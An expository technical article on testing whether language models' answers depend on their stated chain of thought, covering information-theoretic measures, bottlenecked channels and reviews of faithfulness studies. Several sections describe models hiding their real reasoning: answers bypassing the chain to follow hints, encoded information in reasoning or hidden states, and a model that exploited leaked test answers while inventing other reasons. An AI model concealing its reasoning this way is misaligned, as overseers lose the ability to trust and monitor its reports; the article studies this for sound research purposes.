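# Bottlenecked and discrete reasoning channels as a test of whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning

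## What it means for an answer to depend on its stated reasoning

A language model often writes a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning text, before it answers. This text tends to read like a derivation of the answer, but the model still has the question in its input, and nothing in its construction forces it to use the reasoning. The answer can therefore agree with the reasoning without having come from it. A bottlenecked reasoning channel responds to this weakness by requiring the model to first write an intermediate object, such as a few selected words, a list of named concepts, a program or a short text, and then produce its answer from that object alone.

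P is the prompt, which is everything the model receives, including the question and any documents or hints. A is the answer, and C is the channel, the intermediate object between the prompt and the answer. The encoder is the part of the system that writes C from P, and the predictor is the part that produces A from C. One network may be both. The channel's content is called a rationale when someone offers it as the reason for the answer.

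Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe two routes by which a prompt (P) can influence an answer (A). One runs through the chain of thought (C), P → C → A. The other, a bypass, runs directly from P to A. In their example of a bypass, adding a misleading hint to the prompt makes the model change its answer to match the hint, while its chain of thought stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

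### Faithful and plausible explanations

When a model's answer does not depend on its stated reasoning, that reasoning is usually called unfaithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated with it. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the prediction. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, for instance when a system's designers train a separate component to write explanations that resemble human ones. In one of their examples, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

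On their account, asking people to rate explanations therefore measures only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade faithfulness would not need the explanation. Even a measured benefit to users is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction.

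(Some authors use "faithfulness" for something else again, the agreement of an output with the user's input, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers confuse the two senses.)

Full faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare the explanation with. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) name this as a key limitation of their experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Dependence is a narrower property, and an experiment can test for it by changing what the channel holds and checking whether the answer changes.

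### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues break the requirement into three properties, two of which use quantities from information theory. The definitions below follow Scarlett's university lecture notes, *CS5275 Lecture 8* (2025).

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a choice among 16 equally likely options has 4, and a certainty has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains about Y, on average, after one observes X. Mutual information is the difference that the observation makes:

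I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

It is zero when the two variables are independent, and it is symmetric, so that X tells exactly as much about Y as Y tells about X. Conditional mutual information asks how much X adds for someone who already knows a third variable Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

A channel is sufficient when H(A|C) is low, meaning that its content leaves little uncertainty about the answer. It is complete when I(P;A|C) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the channel's content is known. It is necessary when changing its content changes the answer.

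Sufficiency and completeness describe how often values occur together, so one can estimate them from transcripts. Both assume an ideal reader; the usable information, which a reader of limited ability can extract, may be far less. Testing necessity instead requires changing C and observing what happens to A. Jia and colleagues have built entropy, masking and gradient metrics on the three properties, but the definitions do not depend on those metrics.

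### One bit, several models

A toy case shows why all three are needed. The prompt contains a bit F, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the correct answer is F. The encoder writes a rationale that always states F correctly.

Model 1 computes its answer from the prompt without using the rationale, while Model 2 takes its answer from the rationale. No number of transcripts can distinguish them, because the answer A always equals the rationale C in both. The answer has 1 bit of entropy and the rationale removes all of it, so H(A|C) = 0 and I(C;A) = 1 bit. Knowing C leaves no uncertainty for the prompt P to reduce, so I(P;A|C) = 0. Model 1 therefore gets a perfect completeness score even though its entire answer bypasses the rationale.

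We can tell the two models apart by changing the rationale to 0 while leaving F = 1 in the prompt. Model 1 still answers 1, but model 2 now answers 0.

*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) gives the general reason why the statistics fail. Two variables with a common cause share information even when neither influences the other, and in model 1 the prompt is a common cause of the rationale and the answer. Conditioning on the common cause does not help, because conditioning on a variable makes an exact copy of it look irrelevant, however strongly the copy affects other variables. This is why I(C;A|P) is zero for model 2 as well as for model 1. It does help to replace observed probabilities with probabilities under intervention, which causal theorists write with a "do". Pr(A=1 | do(C=1)) and Pr(A=1 | do(C=0)) are both one half for model 1, but 1 and 0 respectively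 for model 2.

In Model 3, the prompt also contains a hint that equals F 75% of the time. Jia and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems with a hint this reliable, attributed to a Stanford professor. Model 3 copies the hint as its answer while its rationale still states F, so the two agree 75% of the time. For a fair bit that flips with probability δ, the mutual information between the original and the result is 1 − H₂(δ), where H₂(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. At δ = 0.25 that entropy is about 0.81, so I(C;A) ≈ 0.19 bits. Because the prompt contains the hint, it fully determines the answer, so I(P;A|C) is about 0.81 bits and checking completeness reveals the bypass. Although the rationale plays no part in the answer, someone who looked only at the 0.19 bits might conclude that it plays a small one.

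Checking whether the rationale predicts the answer can also miss a real dependence. Suppose the prompt contains a second fair bit K, independent of F, and model 4 answers 1 exactly when K and the bit in the rationale differ. The rationale alone then provides no information about the answer, yet for any given prompt, flipping the rationale's bit always flips the answer. Janzing and colleagues use the same construction to show that averaging over contexts can hide a strong influence. Holding the prompt fixed while editing the rationale avoids this problem.

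| Model | Source of the answer | H(A given C) | I(C;A) | I(P;A given C) | Does editing C change A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F, from the prompt | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | F, from the rationale | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | The hint | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.81 | No |
| 4 | The rationale combined with K | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

An interventional version of completeness works better on model 1. It measures how much information about the prompt still reaches the answer when the rationale is fixed by hand and the prompt varies. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) treats this quantity, which goes back to Ay and Polani, as a measure of the controlled direct effect. It is 1 bit for model 1 and zero for model 2.

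### Closing the other routes

All of this testing happens after the fact, on a model that was free to use either route. A designer can instead withhold the prompt from the predictor, so that A can depend on P only through C. That arrangement is a bottleneck, and the data processing inequality applies to it:

if P → C → A, then I(P;A) ≤ I(P;C).

Processing the channel's content cannot create information about the prompt that the channel did not hold. Scarlett's proof starts from the fact that learning C in addition to A cannot raise the average uncertainty about P, so H(P|A) ≥ H(P|A,C). Once C is known, A adds no information about P, so H(P|A,C) = H(P|C). Therefore H(P|A) ≥ H(P|C), and subtracting both sides from H(P) gives I(P;A) ≤ I(P;C). A second version of the inequality bounds I(P;A) by I(C;A).

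Model 1 cannot exist under this arrangement, because a predictor that doesn't see the prompt can get F only from the rationale. More generally, if the answers vary with the prompts at all, that variation must come through the channel, so some change to the channel would change some answer. This dependence comes from the architecture rather than from what the model happened to learn in training.

The property belongs to the channel as a whole, though, and not to each sentence in it. A predictor may use only one sentence out of ten, in which case editing the other nine would not change the answer. The architecture also has to work the way its designer believes it does. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification like any other. Their example is attention weights, which many researchers had taken for built-in explanations until later work cast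 doubt on that view.

A bottleneck also has a size. If the channel consists of m symbols, each from a vocabulary of M, there are Mᵐ possible messages, and no message can carry more than

capacity = m log₂ M bits.

A message of two symbols from a vocabulary of two can take four values, so it carries at most 2 bits. Suppose the question has 16 equally likely answers. A predictor that receives only the message and follows a fixed rule gives one answer per message, so it can be right for at most four of the 16 answers, and its accuracy cannot exceed 25%. Choosing at random among several answers does not raise this limit, because the resulting accuracy is an average over fixed rules that all obey it. If such a system scored 40% on a large test, information would have to be reaching the predictor by some route other than the message.

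With ordinary text the limit is much looser. One hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry about 1,560 bits, much more than most answers need. This capacity includes every possible use of the symbols, even uses that no reader would recognise. Scarlett puts the real information content of English at about 1.34 bits per character, whereas 27 characters used freely could carry about 4.75 bits per character. Leakage is information in a channel beyond what its readable content is supposed to mean. The capacity formula limits the total information in the channel but sets no separate limit on leakage.

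### Written symbols and the states behind them

The capacity formula counts only symbols, but a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, may also pass information through its hidden states, the series of vectors it computes at each position in the text. Later positions read information from earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. In practice, the software stores the vectors needed for this in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

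According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a model writes a token in two steps. It computes a hidden state, which is a vector of real numbers, and then collapses that state into one token. This collapse makes written reasoning discrete. But when the model takes the token back in as input, it computes new states at the token's position while attending to the prompt, so those states reflect the prompt as well as the token.

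Suppose an engineer now stops the answer positions from attending to the prompt but leaves the stored states of the reasoning positions in place. The answer can still draw on information from the prompt, because those states are continuous vectors that the network computed from the prompt. This is a state channel, whereas a token channel passes on only the written symbols. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while a single vector of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each has space for 16,000 bits.

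*HybridThinker* (2026) is an extreme case, in which the model processes the same fixed sequence of special memory tokens after each step of reasoning. As a token channel, this sequence has zero capacity because it never varies, yet the cached states at those tokens serve as a compressed summary of the step. There is also evidence that the hidden states in ordinary chains of thought hold more than the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites a finding by Mehrafarin and colleagues that one can recover the correct answer from a chain's hidden states even when the written chain ends in a wrong answer.

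*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) correctly notes that the cache holds nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens. This is consistent with the point above, because those tokens include the prompt. If the network is run again on the reasoning tokens alone, it produces different states. The remedy is therefore to have the predictor start from the reasoning tokens, with no stored states from the encoder's run. The tokens are then the only channel between the two, and the capacity formula gives that channel's actual capacity.

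### What dependence leaves open

A closed bottleneck guarantees that the answer depends on the channel, but not that the channel's contents describe how the encoder or the predictor did its work. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A function can compute each number from the ones before it, append it to the list, and repeat with the longer list. The entry 42 depends on the earlier entries, so changing the 14 to 15 would make the next number 44. But "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how the function arrived at 42, because it leaves out the multiplications and additions.

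One variant of the function computes two numbers at each call and writes down only the second, so half the intermediate results never appear. Another adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. Its list, 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, is just as useful to the function but misleads anyone else who reads it. Levy and colleagues suspect that the encodings in real language models are far more intricate than this. A test of dependence could not rule out such encodings in a given model, because the shifted list passes the test as easily as the plain one.

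Two degenerate channels satisfy all three properties but contain no reasoning. In the first, the encoder copies the input into the channel, and the predictor solves the problem by itself. The copy is complete because it leaves nothing out. It is sufficient for any predictor that answers consistently, and it is necessary because changing the copied question changes the answer.

In the second case, the encoder solves the problem and the channel carries only the answer. This channel is also sufficient and complete, and editing its contents changes the final answer. Something similar occurs in ordinary chains of thought. Lanham and colleagues note that their model almost always stated its final answer in the last steps of its reasoning. They therefore did not reword whole chains when they tested whether the phrasing mattered, because the stated answer would have survived the rewording and determined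 the result. The reasoning that precedes such a stated answer may have no effect on it.

Reducing the channel's capacity discourages copying the question into it but favours sending only the verdict. Copying all but the shortest questions takes hundreds of bits, while a verdict among 16 options takes four. Shrinking the channel until the question no longer fits therefore leaves the verdict as the shortest message that still earns full marks. The designer needs some other means of getting reasoning into the channel, such as a rule about what it may contain.

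## Chains of thought with the question still in view

An ordinary chain of thought is not a bottleneck, because the model can still see the question when it answers. Leaving the question in view has a practical benefit, since hiding it can lower accuracy. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained one model to answer everyday multiple-choice questions from only the options and a human-written explanation, and another that also saw the question. The first was right 68.6% of the time and the second 80.8%. People write explanations for readers who know the question, so the explanation alone can leave out information the model needs. For example, one question asks what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is that a hamburger with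 friends usually indicates a good time, so "tasty" is a plausible choice for a model that can't see the question.

The price of that extra accuracy is that researchers have to work out afterwards whether the model used the rationale.

### Rationales that help an observer

A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used this idea to score explanations. Their observer is a second language model, the simulator, which sees the input x and the explanation ê and tries to predict the first model's output ŷ. Its accuracy over N examples is

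Acc(ŷ | x, ê) = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, êᵢ],

where 1[·] equals 1 when the simulator predicts the output correctly and 0 when it doesn't.

A simulator's high accuracy may have little to do with the quality of the explanation, because the simulator may be able to guess the output from the input alone, or the explanation may simply give the output away. Hase and colleagues call the second problem label leakage, meaning that the readable text itself reveals the answer, not that it carries hidden extra information. They estimate that human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time for commonsense questions and 97% of the time for SNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

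Their leakage-adjusted score, LAS, subtracts what the simulator achieves from the input alone. It also puts the explanations from which the simulator can predict the output without the input (group 1) apart from the rest (group 0), and weights the two groups equally:

LASₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ (1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ, êᵢ] − 1[ŷᵢ | xᵢ]), summed over the nₖ examples in group k,

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

Suppose 80 explanations out of 100 leak. The simulator gets 60 of those 80 outputs right from the input alone and 76 with the explanation, a gain of 20 percentage points. On the other 20, it drops from 12 right to 10, a loss of 10 points. LAS is then 5 points, whereas a plain average over all 100 examples would be 14.

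A high LAS shows that the explanations help an observer predict the model's answers, but not that they helped the model reach them. One system that Hase and colleagues tested chose its label before writing an explanation, and it wrote the explanation with that label as part of the input. On SNLI it scored 4.34, against 4.31 for human explanations. That result is uncertain, since the 95% interval is ±4.12 and the same design scored −1.31 on commonsense questions. But on both datasets, systems that wrote explanations to fit a given label scored higher than the matching systems that wrote them from the input alone. One would expect this, because text written to support a known answer should help an observer predict that answer.

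Wiegreffe and colleagues use a related score that compares predictions with the correct label instead of the model's own:

rationale quality = accuracy(input and rationale) − accuracy(input alone).

They then used it in two tests of whether a model's labels and rationales are associated. For robustness equivalence, they added random noise to the input word vectors and checked whether labels and rationales broke down together. On one version of the commonsense data, both held up at noise variances up to 15 and failed at 20, where the rationale for the hamburger question became "a hamburger is a hamburger". For feature importance agreement, they used gradients to find the input words that mattered most for the label, masked up to 30% of them and retrained the model. This harmed the rationales more than random masking did. Masking the words that mattered most for the rationale likewise hurt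 the labels.

A model that passes both tests produces its labels and rationales from similar parts of the input. But the model in these experiments outputs its label before its rationale, so the rationale cannot have influenced the label. The two are associated because the input causes both, as in the toy model that ignores its rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions for faithfulness.

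### Information a limited reader can use

To the ideal reader that mutual information assumes, an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, which is no help to anyone who can't break the code. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a class V of permitted readers:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)],

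I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

Here f[x](y) is the probability that reader f assigns to the true value y given x, and ∅ means that the reader is given no input. H_V is the lowest average surprise (the infimum, inf) that any reader in V can achieve, and I_V is how much X reduces it. If V contains every possible function, H_V and I_V are ordinary conditional entropy and mutual information.

Let Y be a fair bit, and let X consist of a random bit K and a second bit that is 1 exactly when Y and K differ. An ideal reader combines the two bits of X and recovers Y, so I(X;Y) = 1 bit. Readers who can use only one of the two bits learn nothing about Y, so for them the usable information I_V(X→Y) is 0. If someone combines the bits for them and gives them the result, they learn Y. Computation can therefore increase usable information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual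 information. A similar effect explains how a chain of thought can be useful. A worked multiplication adds nothing to what the question already determines, but a predictor with limited computing power may be able to get the product from the working and not from the question.

High usable information in a rationale shows that some reader in the class *could* get the answer from it. In the toy model that ignores its rationale, such a reader can still get the full bit from the rationale.

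Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, apply usable information to rationales in ordinary prose. They wanted to penalise rationales that merely restate the question and the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" for a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh. For each input x and label y they build a vacuous rationale b of this kind. One evaluator, g′, predicts the label from b, and another, g, predicts it from b together with the actual rationale r. The score is

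REV(x, y, r) = log g[r,b](y) − log g′[b](y).

If the label's probability is 0.4 given b alone and 0.8 given both b and r, REV is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A positive score means that the rationale adds support for the label, and a negative score means that it shifts probability to other labels.

The vacuous rationale used as the baseline already states the label, so an ideal evaluator could predict the label from it alone, and every REV score would be zero. REV can be positive only because the actual evaluators, which are fine-tuned language models, use this information imperfectly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other evaluators may give different scores.

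REV corrects a real defect in LAS and rationale quality by giving low scores to vacuous rationales, which scored quite high on both. But it is no better than they are as evidence that a model used its rationale. Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of rationale on four datasets, and the kind that a model wrote before choosing its label scored lowest on every dataset, although it is the only kind that could have influenced the model's answer. On a dataset of commonsense questions with good human explanations, these rationales scored 0.560, while the human rationales scored 0.794 and those from a model that received the correct label in advance scored 0.781.

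They also scored chains of thought from two language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were close, at 0.92 and 0.99. For each model, chains followed by correct answers scored about the same as chains followed by incorrect ones. The chains supported the models' answers whether or not the models had used the chains to reach them.

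### Editing the chain

Lanham and colleagues intervened instead. Their 2023 experiments used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, well before the current generation of models trained to reason at length. The researchers sampled 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, from school science to algebra word problems. The chains averaged four sentences.

In the first test, they asked for an answer with none of the chain, then with its first sentence, then with its first two, and so on. They plotted how often the shortened chain gave the same answer as the full one and measured the area over that curve (AOC). An AOC of zero means truncation never changed the answer.

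In the second test, another language model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, did not find it among the options, and chose 4.67%.

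| Task | AOC, truncation | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
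| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks where it did so least often. The gain in accuracy doesn't track this dependence, so a model can evidently depend on reasoning that doesn't help it. On LogiQA the chain adds about one point of accuracy, yet the AOC is the second highest of any task. On HellaSwag the chain changes some answers and makes the model worse overall.

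Lanham and colleagues used the other two tests to check whether the chain might help for reasons unrelated to its readable content. To test for a code hidden in the wording, they had a model that had not seen the question reword the opening sentences, and the original model then finished the chain. Accuracy stayed close to its usual level on almost all tasks. This is evidence against a code in the reworded part, but the original model could have put one in the sentences it wrote afterward. To test whether extra tokens help simply by giving the network more time to compute, they replaced the whole chain with strings of dots as long as the longest chain they had sampled for the question. Accuracy did not rise, and on two tasks it dropped slightly, perhaps because long runs of dots are unlike anything in the training data. For the same reason, the dots can't rule out that a model does unstated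 work while writing sensible text.

Smaller models depended more on the chain. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On sums of two to 16 numbers, the answer also changed less often as the model grew or the sum got easier. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a capable model can already predict the answer confidently without the chain. If so, today's far stronger models may have little need for a chain on questions like these, and testing whether they depend on one would require much harder questions.

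### What an unchanged answer means

Lanham and colleagues call reasoning "post-hoc" when a model produces it after settling on its conclusion, and they distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning. A model might recall a fact, settle on the answer, and then write down that fact as its reason. The text would accurately explain the answer despite coming too late to affect it. Conversely, an answer may depend on text that misdescribes the computation, as with the list of numbers whose author secretly adds 10 to every entry. Showing that reasoning is not post-hoc therefore rules out only some kinds of unfaithfulness.

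An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the reasoning was post-hoc, because the model can work the answer out again from the question. In the earlier toy problem, the prompt contains a bit F and the rationale states it. A model might copy F from the rationale when there is one, and compute F from the prompt when the rationale is blank. Deleting the rationale never changes this model's answer, although in every ordinary run the answer came from the rationale. Flipping the stated bit would reveal this dependence. Another model might check the rationale against the prompt and go by the prompt if they disagree. Neither deleting the rationale nor flipping the bit changes its answer, even if it reads the rationale every time. The inserted-mistake test is especially open to this problem, because the model continues the chain with the question in view and can correct the error without saying so.

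On easy tasks, the accuracy figures alone largely determine the result. The model got 96% of ARC Easy right both with and without a chain, so it must have answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in both conditions. Each multiple-choice question has one right answer, so the chain could have changed at most about 8% of the answers, however the model worked internally. On AQuA, where accuracy was 28% without a chain and 43% with one, the same arithmetic sets no limit. Part of the difference between the two tasks therefore reflects how many changed answers the test could have detected.

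A changed answer is better evidence, but it is still ambiguous, because a damaged chain of thought may confuse a model that would otherwise have ignored it. Hiding the question from the predictor prevents it from answering from the question directly. Work on Markovian training compares how edits to the chain affect models trained with and without access to the question.

### Shared concepts inside the network

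*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) studied the same problem by examining the internal states of five open models. These were newer than Lanham's but much smaller, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a few active features in a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

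Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after a chain of thought, and Wang and colleagues read off the active features at the position of the answer. If S_pred is the set of features active in the direct run and S_cot the set active after the chain, one measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity,

|S_pred ∩ S_cot| / |S_pred ∪ S_cot|.

Two further measures take the strength of each feature into account. All three are correlational: they show that the same concepts turn up in both runs. To find out whether the concepts matter, Wang and colleagues subtracted the shared features from the hidden state r of the direct run, leaving r′, and measured how far the probability of the model's answer ŷ fell:

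Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r′).

Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other features, chosen at random, barely changed it. The effect tended to peak in the middle-to-late layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

Overlap was a poor guide to this effect, and so to which concepts the answers needed. Wang and colleagues split the cases at the median for both overlap and Δp. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected by chance (a lift of 1.08), even though both quantities describe the same features on the same questions.

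The intervention also has a gap, because it removes concepts without changing the text. The direct run has no chain, so nothing the model wrote could have influenced the answer there. Wang and colleagues found similar effects when they repeated the removal in the run with a chain, but the question is in view in that run too and may have activated the shared concepts by itself. They also kept only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, so that gains in accuracy would not distort the comparison. Deleting the whole chain does not change the answers to these questions. A model that never used its chain could therefore still show a large Δp. Wang and colleagues interpret a large Δp as a sign of faithfulness, but it supports only the weaker claim that direct answering and reasoning use the same concepts. Some of the concepts that mattered most never appeared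 in the written chain.

This also explains how the study can report that larger models within a family are more faithful, when Lanham and colleagues found nearly the opposite. On LogiQA, the shared features accounted for 96% of the effect of removing every active feature in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 90% in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. A large model that can answer directly from the question may well use the same concepts whether or not it reasons first, and its answer may well be hard to change by editing its chain of thought.

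### Reasoning left over from training

The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that reinforcement learning often won't remove reasoning that a model doesn't need. The training method samples several responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Each update strengthens the chain of thought and the answer together, whether or not the chain had anything to do with the answer. Text that merely happened to accompany a successful answer can therefore persist.

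Andy Arditi tested this for the post on a model trained to approve or reject loan applications. The model was rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. After training, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first. Arditi then forced it to begin its response with the recommendation, so it had no chain of thought to draw on. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions, and 81.3% with instructions that no longer asked for reasoning.

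Arditi concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format. That is plausible, but the experiment is rather thin. There are only two possible recommendations, so guessing would score 50% if the rule approves about half the applicants. On that assumption, the model kept roughly half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, and the rest may have depended on the chain. The post mentions one way this could happen, in which the model writes some indicator into its reasoning whenever the applicant is Canadian and looks for it when it answers. Arditi also didn't report how the model behaved under the same forcing before reinforcement learning, so the figures can't show how much of its ability to answer directly came from training. Giving the model a chain from a different application would have been more informative, because it would have changed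 the content while keeping the familiar format.

Related experiments by Arditi and colleagues give the mechanism some independent support. They varied the hidden rule and recorded how often the model mentioned the attribute the rule depended on. After training, the model tended to mention the attribute more if doing so had gone along with correct answers before training, and less if it had gone along with wrong ones. For example, under a rule that approves applicants with *negative* net income, mentioning income tends to go along with wrong answers, because the model usually treats a high income as a good sign. Training then favours chains of thought that discuss something else, such as the applicant's degree, while the model learns to apply the rule without mentioning income.

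The post also describes research at Anthropic on a model that found the answers to a multiple-choice test leaked into its prompt and invented other reasons for choosing them. Reinforcement learning made the model slightly more likely to mention the leak, but the improvement then levelled off. According to the author, once a model can reach the answer without stating the real reason, stating it earns no extra reward.

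A penalty on length would probably remove unused text, as one commenter suggested and the author accepted. It would also reward the model for packing more meaning into fewer tokens, possibly in a form that people can't read. The author expects that a model under this penalty would eventually write no reasoning at all on a task as simple as the loan rule.

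## Extracted rationales: predicting from selected words alone

A simple way to stop a model from answering out of the full input is to delete most of the input before the model answers. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together to do this. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a text, and the other, the predictor, has to classify the text from those words alone. If a reviewer gives a beer five stars for its appearance, the selected words might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The selector is the encoder in this design. (Lei and colleagues call it the generator and, confusingly, call the predictor the encoder.)

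Selection also restricts the channel to words from the input, so the selector can't write "positive" unless the reviewer did. But there are other ways for it to send only the verdict.

### The mask and how to train it

The selector reads a text x and produces a mask m, which has a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it deletes. The channel is

z = m ⊙ x,

where ⊙ multiplies the two position by position. Kept words stay where they were and deleted words become blanks. Nobody tells the selector which words to keep, because the training data contains only texts and ratings. The cost of a mask for one review is

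cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ mₜ + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|.

The λ₁ term penalises every word kept. The λ₂ term penalises every switch between keeping and deleting, which favours phrases over scattered words.

Neural networks normally learn through many small adjustments, but a word is either in the mask or out of it. Lei and colleagues therefore have the selector output a probability for each mask, sample a few masks, and estimate the gradient for the selector's parameters θ as

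E[cost × ∂ log p(m|x) / ∂θ].

Following this gradient downhill makes cheap masks more likely and expensive ones less likely. The method, a form of reinforcement learning called REINFORCE, gives noisy estimates because a text has so many possible masks. Later systems often use the Gumbel-Softmax trick instead. It adds random noise to the selector's log probability and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1, which behaves much like a coin flip but has a gradient. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses the "straight-through" version, in which the predictor receives a hard 0 or 1 and only the gradient calculation uses the soft value. (Soft values can carry hidden information of their own, as they do in concept bottleneck models.)

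Lei and colleagues tested their system on beer reviews that averaged 145 words. When predicting the appearance rating, it kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences that annotators marked as about appearance. For words chosen by their attention weights, the figure was 80.6%. The selector evidently found the right topic without any instruction, but this measure doesn't show that the words it kept were the reasons for the rating.

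### The information bottleneck objective

The charge λ₁ controls the length of a rationale only indirectly. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, start instead from the principle that the channel Z should hold as much information as possible about the label Y and as little as possible about the input X. With β as the price of information about the input, the aim is to minimise

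β I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

Neither quantity is practical to compute for a neural network, so the derivation replaces each with a bound.

The information that the selected words Z carry about the label Y is I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y) is fixed by the data. Any predictor q has an expected cross-entropy loss, E[−log q(y|z)], of at least H(Y|Z), so H(Y) minus this loss is a lower bound on I(Z;Y). Ordinary training reduces the loss and therefore raises the bound.

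Information about the input, I(X;Z), is the average over inputs of KL[p(z|x) ‖ p(z)]. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL[p ‖ r] = Σ p log(p/r), measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution r. Here p(z) is the distribution of the channel's contents over all possible inputs, which nobody can calculate, so Paranjape and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(z), the prior. The resulting average equals I(X;Z) plus KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)]. Because KL divergence is never negative, this average is an upper bound on I(X;Z).

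The last step brings in the mask. Their selector works on whole sentences and keeps sentence j with probability θⱼ(x), whereas the prior keeps every sentence with the same probability π. The divergence then splits into one part for the mask and another for the text of the kept sentences. If a sentence's chance of selection is unrelated to how probable the text is, the text part averages to the constant πH(X), and they drop it. What remains is

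E[−log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σ KL(θⱼ ‖ π),

KL(θ ‖ π) = θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π)).

Suppose π is 0.2. Keeping a sentence for certain uses 2.3 bits and deleting it for certain uses 0.3, so a mask that keeps two sentences out of ten uses about 7.2 bits. Keeping a third sentence adds 2 bits, which is worthwhile only if it improves the prediction enough. The prior controlled length much better than a direct penalty did. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, the target was to keep 20% of sentences. Models trained with the prior kept 22%, while those trained with the penalty kept 4%.

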